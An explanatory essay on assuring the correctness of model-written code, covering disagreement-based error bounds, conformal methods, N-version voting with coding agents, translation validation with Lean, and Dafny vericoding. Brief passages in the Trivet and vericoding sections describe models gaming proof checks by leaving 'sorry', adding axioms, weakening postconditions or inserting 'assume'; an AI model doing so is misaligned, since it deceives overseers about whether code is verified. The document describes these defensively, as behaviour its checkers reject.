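All these calculations need someone to judge whether a program is correct. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) learn something about the error rate without a judge by having a model write several programs for the same task, running them on the same inputs and looking for disagreements. Incoherence is the chance that two such programs give different outputs on a random input, and error is the chance that one gives the wrong output.

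```text
incoherence ≤ 2 × error
```

When two programs disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, which is twice the average error. The average error is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. For example, if pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the average error is at least 5%.

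Valentin and colleagues tested the idea with 16 models on two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and a fuzzer generated 1,000 inputs by altering existing ones. They used reference solutions only to measure how well the method worked.

| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with some error in which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
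| Average error over all problems | 30% | 11% |
| Average error where the programs never disagreed | 19% | 5% |

Ranking the 16 models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

The last row of the table matters most for assurance. If the ten programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may still all be wrong in the same way. Incoherence therefore gives only a lower bound on the error, and a team that wants to rely on a program needs an upper bound.

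Valentin and colleagues also give a rule for how many comparisons are enough, which applies the zero-failure bound to disagreement. If 299 independent comparisons show no disagreement, the incoherence is below 1% with 95% confidence. This result limits only how often the programs differ.

Sampling more programs finds more errors but costs more. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per problem revealed 40% of the problems where the model made errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. The cost for the whole set rose from about $2 to $9 and then $44. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81%, because the programs became more varied. The method relies on differences between programs, so it can't detect errors when a model is set up to repeat its output exactly, even though that repeatability helps engineers debug the model.

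The guarantee of no false alarms depends on each input having a single correct output. Valentin and colleagues include this assumption in their definitions, and it is reasonable for short benchmark problems. For a request as loose as the one for a note-taking app, a disagreement between two programs would not prove that either was wrong.

Comparing programs from different models can expose some errors that one model makes consistently. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that disagreement across models was a better guide to which programs to reject than disagreement among programs from one model, especially when very few incorrect programs could be accepted. The comparison helps less when different models often make the same mistake.

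### Methods that come with a guarantee

A family of methods related to conformal prediction guarantees a maximum error rate, which the user chooses. The user collects calibration tasks with known right answers and sets a cutoff that keeps errors on them low enough. If future tasks come from the same source, their error rate will also stay below the chosen level, with a stated confidence. The guarantee covers the average over many tasks, not any particular program. The user has to calibrate again whenever the model changes.

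*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) lets the generator answer "I don't know". The system accepts a program if the average probability the model gave its tokens is above a cutoff, chosen so that no more than a set share of the accepted programs are wrong. The calibration programs used to set it are judged against hundreds of inputs and outputs, collected by running a fuzzer on a known correct solution.

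On APPS, a set of programming problems, 43% of the programs GPT-4o wrote were wrong. Jeong and colleagues set a limit of 30% on the share of accepted programs that could be wrong, with 90% confidence. The system accepted only 34% of the programs, and 22% of those were still wrong. The guarantee held, but a team using the system would have had to find another way to write the other two-thirds.

The guarantee also covers only a lenient definition of correctness, under which a program counted as correct if it would pass at least 65% of the generated tests. In this experiment the leniency made little difference, because the share of wrong programs was almost the same under the ordinary pass@1 measure.

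Tests of the program in question are better evidence than the model's own confidence. In a separate experiment with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on MBPP, half of the score came from the results of tests held back for scoring. The share of wrong programs fell from 49% to about 15%, and the system still accepted 58%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents RisCoSet, a method that keeps part of a program instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. RisCoSet treats a program as a tree of nested parts, such as a function, the loop inside it and the comparison inside that. It removes the parts where the model's uncertainty was highest until it can guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that some way of filling the gaps gives a correct program.

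At a risk level of 15%, RisCoSet removed up to 24.5% less code than the best earlier method, but it can still remove a lot. In one MBPP experiment, Xu and colleagues saved effort by testing only some of the calibration programs, which loosened the guarantee. RisCoSet removed 72% of the syntax tree on average when the target was for 85.5% of partial programs to have a correct completion, and only 3% when the target was 63%.

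An empty program would meet any target, since someone could complete it into anything. The guarantee is therefore useful only to the extent that code remains. A developer also has to write the missing part correctly, and the guarantee does not cover this.

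## Does generating several versions and taking a vote remove the errors?

Voting among several versions of a program removes many errors, but not the ones that most of the versions share. In a June 2026 experiment with coding agents, voting among three versions at a time cut the average number of failures by two-thirds. If versions failed independently, as the standard formula assumes, the cut would have been more than 99%.

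### The arithmetic of a vote

In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. Every version runs on each input, and a small program called the voter selects the majority's output. Writing a program several times was expensive, so the method stayed rare outside safety-critical systems, but language models have made extra versions cheap.

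A two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two versions fail. If each fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

```text
exactly two fail:   3 × p² × (1 − p)
all three fail:     p³
the vote fails:     3p² − 2p³
```

If each version fails once in 1,000 inputs, the vote fails about three times in a million. The formula also seems to offer a way around the limits of testing. A team could test three versions on 300,000 inputs each, conclude that each fails less than once in 100,000, and claim that the vote fails less than once in three billion. Testing the voted system directly to support the same claim would take about ten billion inputs.

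### Why versions fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind the formula. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each version checked radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It produced 241 true-or-false results, and one wrong result counted as a failure. After passing 200 random tests, all 27 versions ran on a million more, with a thoroughly tested 28th program supplying the right answers.

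Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 such shared failures would be expected, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The common faults Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities, so the students had not copied from each other. In one of these faults, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. One possible explanation for the shared faults is that compilers and tests catch random slips but miss the mistakes people tend to make.

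Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written independently can fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Then:

```text
one version fails:        average of θ(x)   = p
two versions both fail:   average of θ(x)²  = p² + variance of θ(x)
```

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, a failure in one version suggests that the input is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too. The table applies this to four made-up cases. In all of them, a single version fails on 0.1% of inputs.

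| Hard inputs | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.028% |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 600 | 60% | 0.108% |

In the last row, the vote does worse than a single version because most versions are wrong on the hard inputs, and adding more versions would make it worse still. Eckhardt and Lee also analyzed a milder case, in which at most 10% of programmers write a version that fails on any given input. Five versions improved reliability about a hundredfold; if failures were independent, the gain would have been more than 100,000-fold.

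Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended this model to versions that come from different development processes. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result then depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both processes. If versions from one process tend to work on the inputs where versions from the other tend to fail, a pair can fail together less often than independence predicts. This is the theoretical case for mixing models or programming languages.

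### The 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. The study used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. The agents worked from the original specification, with 15 examples and a ready-made function for comparing numbers.

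Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not deliver the required program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong output. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they had written in Python. They also worked out the result of a vote for every possible group of three programs.

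| | Single versions | Voted triples |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48 | 17,296 |
| Never failed | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. One very bad version inflates the expected number, which makes the excess look milder than the students'. It failed so often that chance alone would produce about 85 inputs on which it and another version both failed. Within a single language, the excess was much larger. Independent failures would have coincided on 24 inputs among the Python programs, five among the Rust programs and three among the Pascal programs, but the actual number was 419 in each language. Shape of Code gets slightly different counts for each language but reaches the same conclusion.

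The number 419 recurs because one fault was so common. Eighteen versions each failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If all 18 shared a fault that shows up on the same 419 inputs, 5,406 triples would contain at least two of these versions. The number of triples that failed was 5,452, and they failed about 416 times each on average. Voting completely hid the fault when only one version in a triple had it, but had no effect when two or three did.

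Much of the drop in the average came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without that program, single versions would have averaged 173 failures instead of 387. A team that can't tell which of its versions is the bad one still benefits from this protection.

### Does it help to mix languages, agents or models?

Changing the language did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both had failures, 81 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent helped slightly at most. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%).

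Ron and colleagues did not measure the effect of the model separately from that of the agent. Four of the five agents ran only their own company's models, so the comparison between agents partly reflects differences between models.

The choice of agent mattered more than mixing agents. None of the 11 accepted Codex programs ever failed, so a vote among any three of them would have been correct every time, while in a mixed triple two faulty programs from other agents could outvote a correct one from Codex. But it took a million tests and a reference program to show that the Codex programs were this reliable.

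Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of model, programming language and prompt style in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed a few basic tests, they calculated the improvement from a vote among three programs as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

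| What varies | Same in all three versions | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, but even mixed groups got less than half of the expected improvement. The share of problems solved completely rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with three versions and 91% with five. The best pairing of models solved 97%, slightly less than the 98% that one of the two, GPT-OSS, solved alone.

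Almeida and colleagues found a larger benefit from mixing languages. They studied pairs of programs for three small problems and counted a failure only when both programs were wrong, which assumes that something can tell which output to use. On one problem, when the average program failed once in 20,000 inputs, pairing model-written C++ and Java programs cut failures by a factor of about 44,000. The factor was about 4,800 for pairs drawn from all the model-written programs. Almeida and colleagues warn that figures this extreme can depend on a single leftover fault. Mixing languages probably helps against faults that one language encourages, such as integer overflow in C, but not against a mistake in geometry.

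The best pairs usually combined a model's program with one a person wrote before language models were common. On a problem about factorials, when the average program failed once in 100,000 inputs, such pairs cut failures by a factor of 407, compared with 212 for two human-written programs and 119 for two model-written ones. A team that already has an old, human-written version may therefore do better to pair a new program with that version than with a second model's program.

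It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

### Which parts of the specification caused the shared faults?

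Most of the agents' failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For example, the points (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (1, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. If the permitted radius is 2, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

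Two other conditions concern the angle at the middle of three points. The specification lets programmers measure the angle clockwise or counterclockwise. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the supplied function compares only six significant digits. Six digits distinguish small angles more finely than large ones, so the direction can change the result in borderline cases. Some Gemini programs measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program, and the experiment counted the resulting differences as failures.

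Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for the angles, where the specification states an equivalence that does not hold. It is less convincing for the circles, because the specification plainly states the condition, that the points can be contained "within or on a circle", and the agents got the geometry wrong. Knight and Leveson ruled out the specification as a cause of the shared faults in their own experiment, partly because they had revised it after an earlier study.

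Voting cannot correct an error in the specification. If the specification had given the wrong radius for one of the circle conditions, all 48 programs would presumably have used that radius, and the vote would have been unanimous. Gaps in the specification can have a similar effect. In the AfterVibe study, separate agents tended to fill a gap with the same wrong solution.

### What a team can claim for a voted system

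Voting can be worthwhile even when the versions do not fail independently. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions are more reliable than a single good one and cost-effective in the long run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agreed that experiments show an improvement "on average". The agents' triples fit this pattern, and their versions cost far less to produce than those Hatton considered.

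But a team cannot use the formula to claim a reliability figure. The triples averaged 131 failures per million inputs, about 290 times the 0.45 that the formula predicts from the agents' average failure rate of 0.000387. A team also cannot justify the formula by showing that its own versions are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability levels life-critical software needs. The team can still test the voted system as a single program, but it then needs as many tests as any other program would.

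The 2026 experiment covers one small numerical problem, so it gives little evidence about long-running services that store data. It includes only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so repeating it could give different failure counts. Ron and colleagues also needed a complete reference program to count the failures. Few teams have one, and those that do could use it instead of generating several versions and taking a vote.

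Voting was also unusually easy because every output was true or false, so three versions always produced a majority on each one. Correct programs that return decimal numbers may differ in the last digit, and two correct summaries of a document will almost never match. A voter for such outputs needs a rule for when two answers are close enough, and a mistake in that rule affects every version.

### Voting once, before release

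Running three versions permanently triples the computing required, and the team has to update all three whenever the requirements change. It takes less computing and maintenance to generate many programs, run them on the same test inputs, and commit the one whose outputs agree most with the others. The vote then protects only against faults that the test inputs expose, because only the committed program runs afterwards.

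Grouping programs whose outputs match exactly works poorly, since two valid programs that differ on one edge case fall into different groups. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) instead picks the program whose outputs differ least from those of all the others. With one small Qwen model, this raised accuracy above 40% with as few as 32 programs per problem, while exact grouping improved it only slightly.

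Voting can also make the result worse. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, and otherwise makes mistakes that are all different. A vote among many attempts will nearly always choose the common mistake. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) calls this the "popularity trap" and finds that different models often make the same mistake. Shared mistakes also limit how well incoherence, the disagreement among generated programs, can estimate error.

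Instead of more versions, a team might ask the model for a check on the program, such as a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. That does not guarantee that the check's errors are independent of the program's either. In an example from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), a model wrote a postcondition separately from the program, but the postcondition used the same faulty method and accepted the wrong answer.

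## Can every output be checked so that the tool need not be trusted?

A team that can check everything a tool produces does not need to trust the tool. Unlike a test, the check must cover every possible input, and the checking program must be reliable. Such checks now work for short pieces of compiler output and for many small programs, and in 2026 two researchers used AI agents to prove properties of a complete operating-system kernel. Chance still affects whether a model finds a proof, how long the search takes and what it costs, but it does not affect whether a finished proof is valid.

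### An untrusted generator and a trusted checker

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone who hears that they are 83 and 97 can check by multiplying, even if the other person guessed. Checking a proof about a program is likewise much easier than finding one. For a source program *S* and a translation *C*, a reliable checker satisfies:

```text
for all S and C:
if    Check(S, C) = accept
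then  every behaviour of C is one that S permits
```

This statement holds whether the generator is a conventional compiler, a model that gives a different answer every time, or a model that an attacker has poisoned. Only the checker and its definitions of what *S* and *C* mean must be trusted. A bad generator can waste time by producing output that the checker rejects, but it cannot get a wrong translation accepted. Leroy pointed out that an unproved compiler combined with a proven checker gives as strong a guarantee as a proven compiler, and CompCert uses such a checker when it assigns registers.

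Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman named this approach translation validation in 1998. George Necula applied it in 2000 to an optimising compiler, comparing the program before and after each optimisation pass. Necula had already proposed proof-carrying code in 1997, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it satisfies a safety policy, such as never accessing memory outside its own area. The recipient only has to run a small checker, because the supplier has already done the harder work of finding the proof.

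The two ideas differ in where the specification comes from. Translation validation uses the source program as the specification, whereas proof-carrying code requires someone to write a policy, and the proof covers only that policy. A program with a wrong tax formula could still carry a valid proof of memory safety.

### A small equivalence check

Compiler developers already use translation validation on LLVM. Their main tool is Alive2, which compares a piece of LLVM's intermediate code before and after an optimisation. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, set out the rule that the new version must follow on every input:

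- If the old version does something undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new version may do anything.
- If the old version returns an ill-defined value, which LLVM calls poison, the new version may return any value but must not do anything undefined itself.
- Otherwise the new version must return the same value.

Consider an optimiser that replaces the comparison `n + 1 > n` with `true`. The checker asks whether any `n` breaks the rule.

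| Type of `n` | Input to examine | Old version | New version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, 32 bits | 2,147,483,647 | Overflows, so the result is poison | True | Allowed |
| Unsigned, 32 bits | 4,294,967,295 | Wraps to 0, so the result is false | True | Wrong |

For signed numbers, the old version returns true on every other input, so the optimisation is valid. For unsigned numbers, the checker rejects the optimisation and reports 4,294,967,295 as a counterexample, which a developer can confirm by hand.

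Alive2 turns both versions into a logical formula and has an automated solver search for an input that breaks the rule, instead of trying inputs one by one. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *ForTress* that an earlier tool, Alive, found eight incorrect optimisations among more than 300, and that ARM-TV, which extends the method to ARM machine code, found dozens of previously unknown bugs in LLVM. Such a validator could in principle replace the tests that Fang and colleagues used to judge model-written ARM code, though ARM-TV's developers designed it for LLVM's own output.

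The solver handles only one number width at a time and follows a loop for only a fixed number of iterations. Multiplication and division can also be too hard for it. For example, dividing `x` by `y`, rounding down and multiplying by `y` can never give more than `x`, but Alive2 could not confirm this for 32-bit numbers in two hours.

### Trivet: a model writes the proofs

Liao and colleagues built Trivet to handle such cases. It uses the proof assistant Lean, a system for writing proofs in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. Trivet has GPT-5.5 look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time.

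For the proof, conventional software first translates both versions into Lean and states the theorem that the new version follows the rule. It splits the theorem into cases and proves those in which the old version is undefined or ill-defined, since the rule allows nearly anything there. The model has to prove the remaining cases by showing that the two versions return the same value and that the new one introduces no undefined behaviour. If Lean's kernel rejects the proof, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

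To find a counterexample, the model proposes specific inputs, and conventional software evaluates both versions on them inside Lean. The model gets five attempts. In one case, it proposed 2-bit and 3-bit numbers on which the old version returned 0, while the new one shifted a 2-bit number by two places, which gives poison in LLVM.

A model could also try to get a proof accepted without proving anything. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unproved steps, and a model might leave one in, add a convenient axiom or change the theorem. Trivet rejects the proof if the model has done any of these.

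| Optimisations tested | Number | Solved by Trivet | Solved by Alive2 in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one width | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Invalid, one width | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Valid, all permitted widths | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Invalid, all permitted widths | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | Not compared |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | Not compared |

The comparison overstates how often Alive2 fails, because Liao and colleagues chose half of the one-width cases for their difficulty for solvers. Alive2 took less than a second on each of the 15 easier valid cases, while Trivet's median was almost eight minutes. It would make sense to run Alive2 first and use Trivet only for the cases Alive2 doesn't resolve.

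The optimisation in the one unsolved case multiplied `x` by `n` instead of using a loop to add `x` to a total `n` times. The two give the same result for ordinary numbers, but if `n` is zero and `x` is poison, the loop never uses `x` and returns 0, while the product is poison. The model ran out of attempts before finding this counterexample, but it also produced no proof, so the invalid optimisation was not approved.

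Trivet covers only integer instructions and one simple form of loop. It does not cover memory access or decimal arithmetic. Its guarantee also depends on the Lean definitions of LLVM's instructions, which Liao and colleagues had to extend. A mistake in those definitions could make a false claim provable.

A proof without loops took 11 minutes on average and cost about $1.50, which is far too much for every optimisation in every build. But a proof that covers all permitted widths only has to be found once, and the compiler can then apply the optimisation any number of times.

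### ForTress: taking the model out of the build

ForTress applies this effort-saving approach to a whole translator from Fortran, an old language common in scientific computing, to Python. Fortran's `ANINT` and Python's `np.round` both round to the nearest whole number, but `ANINT` rounds halves away from zero, while `np.round` rounds them to the nearest even number. `ANINT` therefore turns 2.5 into 3, and `np.round` turns it into 2. In one physics package, this difference changed three components of a result from −4 to 4.

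Dai and colleagues asked two Claude models to translate 50 snippets that used `ANINT` or a related function. On average, Opus 4.6 got 46.5 wrong and the newer Opus 5.5 got 34.5 wrong. Correcting one translation, or writing the correction into the model's instructions, does not ensure the model will get the next one right.

ForTress therefore has the model write translation rules. Each rule consists of a pattern to look for in the Fortran code, a guard that limits when the rule applies, and the Python code to produce. The process has five steps:

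1. Conventional software reads the Fortran and applies the matching rules. If no rule fits, it reports the gap and does not guess.
2. The model writes or revises a rule to fill the gap, and the software repeats the translation.
3. Other software runs the Fortran and Python versions on the same inputs and compares even their intermediate results. The model gets any mismatch as a fault to repair.
4. The model states in Lean that the rule preserves meaning and tries to prove it. If it cannot, it looks for a counterexample. The kernel checks the proof or the counterexample.
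5. Human experts check that the Lean definitions match the two languages and that each theorem describes the rule that the translator really uses.

For `ANINT`, the model proved that the `np.round` rule fails at 2.5. It then wrote a rule that drops the fraction and, if the fraction was at least a half, moves the result one step away from zero. It proved that this rule is correct for every real number.

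Once the library has the rules it needs, the translator runs without a model and gives the same output every time. A repaired rule also stays repaired, which is the main advantage over freezing a model. Translating 15 scientific packages this way cost $960 in model usage, compared with $1,721 when Opus 5.5 translated the code directly. For 14 of the packages, rules from the other packages covered more than 90% of the kinds needed.

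The translated programs matched the Fortran's results bit for bit on every benchmark test. Two packages needed controlled starting conditions because the original Fortran read uninitialized memory. Opus 5.5 working directly, with the same kind of test feedback, failed on two packages and reached no reliable result on two others.

The proofs cover less than the tests might suggest. Dai and colleagues keep 188 audit records for their 193 rules:

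| State of the audit | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved without extra conditions | 80 |
| Proved if extra conditions hold | 41 |
| Needs behaviour or guarantees outside the Lean definitions | 25 |
| Unfinished | 42 |

The extra conditions matter because the rules do not always enforce them. One proof assumes that array positions are in range. Fortran treats the section from position 1 to −1 as empty, but Python counts −1 from the end of the array and may return elements. The proofs also ignore rounding, so only testing supports the bit-for-bit agreement.

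ForTress also does not prove each translated program correct, so the translator must again be trusted, along with the experts' judgment that the Lean theorems describe the translator's rules. But unlike a language model, the translator is code that people can read.

### Writing a program together with its proof

If a model writes a new program from a request, there is no source program to compare it with, and somebody has to write a formal specification. Dafny is a programming language made for this. The following Dafny method divides `x` by `b` through repeated subtraction:

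```text
method Divide(x: nat, b: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires b > 0
  ensures  x == q * b + r && r < b
{
  q := 0;
  r := x;
  while r >= b
    invariant x == q * b + r
  {
    r := r - b;
    q := q + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which every caller must satisfy. Without it, a caller could pass zero for `b` and the loop would never end. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold when the method finishes. For 7 divided by 3, the quotient must be 2 and the remainder 1.

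The `invariant` line is a loop invariant, a statement that must hold before the loop starts and after every round. At the start, `q` is zero and `r` is `x`, so it holds. Each round subtracts `b` from `r` and adds one to `q`, so `q * b + r` stays the same. When the loop stops, `r` is less than `b`, which together with the invariant gives the postcondition. This argument covers any number of rounds, whereas Alive2 has to stop at a fixed number. Without the invariant, Dafny rejects the method even though the method is correct, because Dafny has no other information about what the loop did to `q` and `r`.

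Dafny, like Verus for Rust, passes these small steps to an automated solver. Lean usually needs a more detailed proof but can express a wider range of mathematics. Either way, the work used to be laborious. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that the proof in published projects has often been three to ten times as long as the code.

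In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could generate a program and its proof from a formal specification, which they call "vericoding". Nine models attempted more than 2,000 tasks in each language, mostly with five tries per task.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
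| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The combined figures are more useful than an ordinary pass@k score because the verifier shows which attempt succeeded, so a team could run all nine models and keep whatever passes.

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus and Lean were harder partly because Verus proofs must handle machine integers that overflow and because models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. They also found that some specifications were too weak, so a verified program did not always do what the task's writer intended.

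Progress since then is easiest to follow on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs stripped of their invariants and other hints. The model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. In June 2024 the best score was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figure, 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, but only on a held-out part of the benchmark, so the last two scores are not strictly comparable. Newer models may also have seen some of these public programs in training.

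Opus 4.7 did slightly better, at 97.6%, when it had to write the code as well as the proof. One likely reason is that a model can then choose a program that is easy to prove correct, but such programs can be inefficient. Breen and colleagues had their system solve newly translated competition problems in Dafny, then ran 127 of the verified solutions on the original tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 took too long or used too much memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications did not limit running time, and Dafny's conversion to Python slowed the programs further.

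A model that writes both the program and the proof also has more ways to pass verification without proving the original specification. It can weaken the postcondition or add an `assume` statement, which Dafny accepts without proof. Ma and colleagues therefore extract the specification from each submission, compare it with the original and search the proof for unproved assumptions. A team that accepts model-written proofs needs such a check as part of its trusted base.

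A proof can also miss errors in a program if it is about a copy of that program in another language. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports a system that uses Dafny to reason about Python code. It produced proofs for 72 of 103 correct programs, but also for 5 of 103 that the benchmark labelled incorrect. The system depends on a faithful translation into Dafny as well as a valid proof, and FORGE's translation of Java for its verifiers had the same weakness.

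### From single functions to whole systems

Real programs consist of many parts whose proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module projects translated into Lean. The agents had to write all the functions and prove all 2,705 specifications. The best agent completed 27 projects, and 10 were not completed by any agent.

Agents failed mostly where a property involved several modules. They tended to try to prove each specification separately, but large proofs usually need a shared library of intermediate results. On harder projects, they also rewrote functions in ways that broke proofs elsewhere. A small edit to a program can therefore require a lot of new proof work, even if it changes the program's behaviour only locally.

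Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof, about 240 for every line of the kernel. They did not have to read the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq checked them. But the agent had expert direction, since the two researchers designed the overall approach themselves and wrote prompts that came to about three times the length of their paper.

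The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One resulting theorem states that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem holds even when several processor cores run at once and the power can fail at any moment. It does not guarantee that the system ever prints anything, or that one process cannot leak data to another.

The proof is about the binary, not the C code, so the compiler, linker and build scripts do not have to be trusted. The guarantee would be just as strong if a language model had compiled the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still rely on Rocq and on a detailed formal description of the processor, memory and devices. They found and fixed a bug in the processor description during the work.

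Repeatability is still useful here because the theorem applies to one exact file. If the toolchain produced a different binary at every build, somebody would have to adapt the proof each time.

### What remains random

A model may find a proof on one attempt and miss it on the next. GPT-5.5 solved 55% of DafnyBench in a single attempt and 89% when Breen and colleagues gave it the verifier's error messages and let it try again. Proving time also varies, and Trivet took from 2 to 29 minutes on the optimisations it proved for all permitted widths.

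This randomness affects whether the team gets an answer, but the check determines whether an accepted answer is right. A failed search is mostly an inconvenience when the model writes code to be committed, because the team can try again later. If the model runs inside the build, a failed search could stop a release, so the build needs a fallback, such as using a conventional compiler's output whenever the model's translation fails the check.

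Automated solvers are also somewhat unpredictable. Solvers such as Z3 search for proofs using rules of thumb, and a harmless edit, such as renaming a variable or reordering two functions, can change the course of the search. A proof that took a second may then time out, so the checker lacks locality of change, as defined earlier. Regenerating the code makes this worse, because the model may change many names and reorder much of the code at once.

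A verifier's verdict can also depend on the computer it runs on. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), which reports on 37 verified algorithms, notes that verification time depends on the hardware and the verifier's settings as well as the structure of the proof. If the solver has a time limit in seconds, a busy machine can change the verdict, as happened with the model checker that Mahmud and colleagues used. Teams can reduce the problem by fixing the solver's version and capping the number of steps it takes instead of its running time.

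An unstable solver normally errs on the safe side by failing to prove something true. But a team that sees many such failures may start to ignore them or waste days rewriting proofs that were fine.

A finished Lean proof contains every step, so Lean's kernel can check it without a search. The kernel only confirms that each step follows from the rules, and the same proof always gets the same result. Rechecking the whole ForTress proof library takes under two minutes. The scripts that people and models write to build Lean proofs can still break when a library changes, but a team can commit the finished proof with the code and record the versions it needs, so the model has to succeed only once.

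### Cheaper checks that prove less

Constrained decoding checks the output while the model is writing it. Before the server draws each token, conventional software rules out every token that would break a fixed rule, usually the grammar of a programming language. Enforcing such a grammar could have prevented most of the invalid instructions that models wrote in CompilerEval, but not the wrong results.

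Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, wants to extend this method to security. Livshits argues that an AI system that checks another's code for flaws will always miss rare ones, and that only hard limits on what a model may write can rule them out. Examples of such limits are inserting a bounds check before every array access and cleaning all text before it goes into a web page.

This is difficult because most models write from beginning to end, so the software can check only the part of the program written so far. If that part has not cleaned a user's input, a later line may still do so. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which produce a whole draft and refine it, but offers no measurements of how well this would work.

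Livshits also doubts that formal verification suits developers who let a model write most of their code, because they would have to confirm specifications and settle unclear cases, and many are used to accepting whatever the model suggests. This objection is serious for proofs that depend on a new specification, but much weaker for translation validation, where the source program already serves as the specification.

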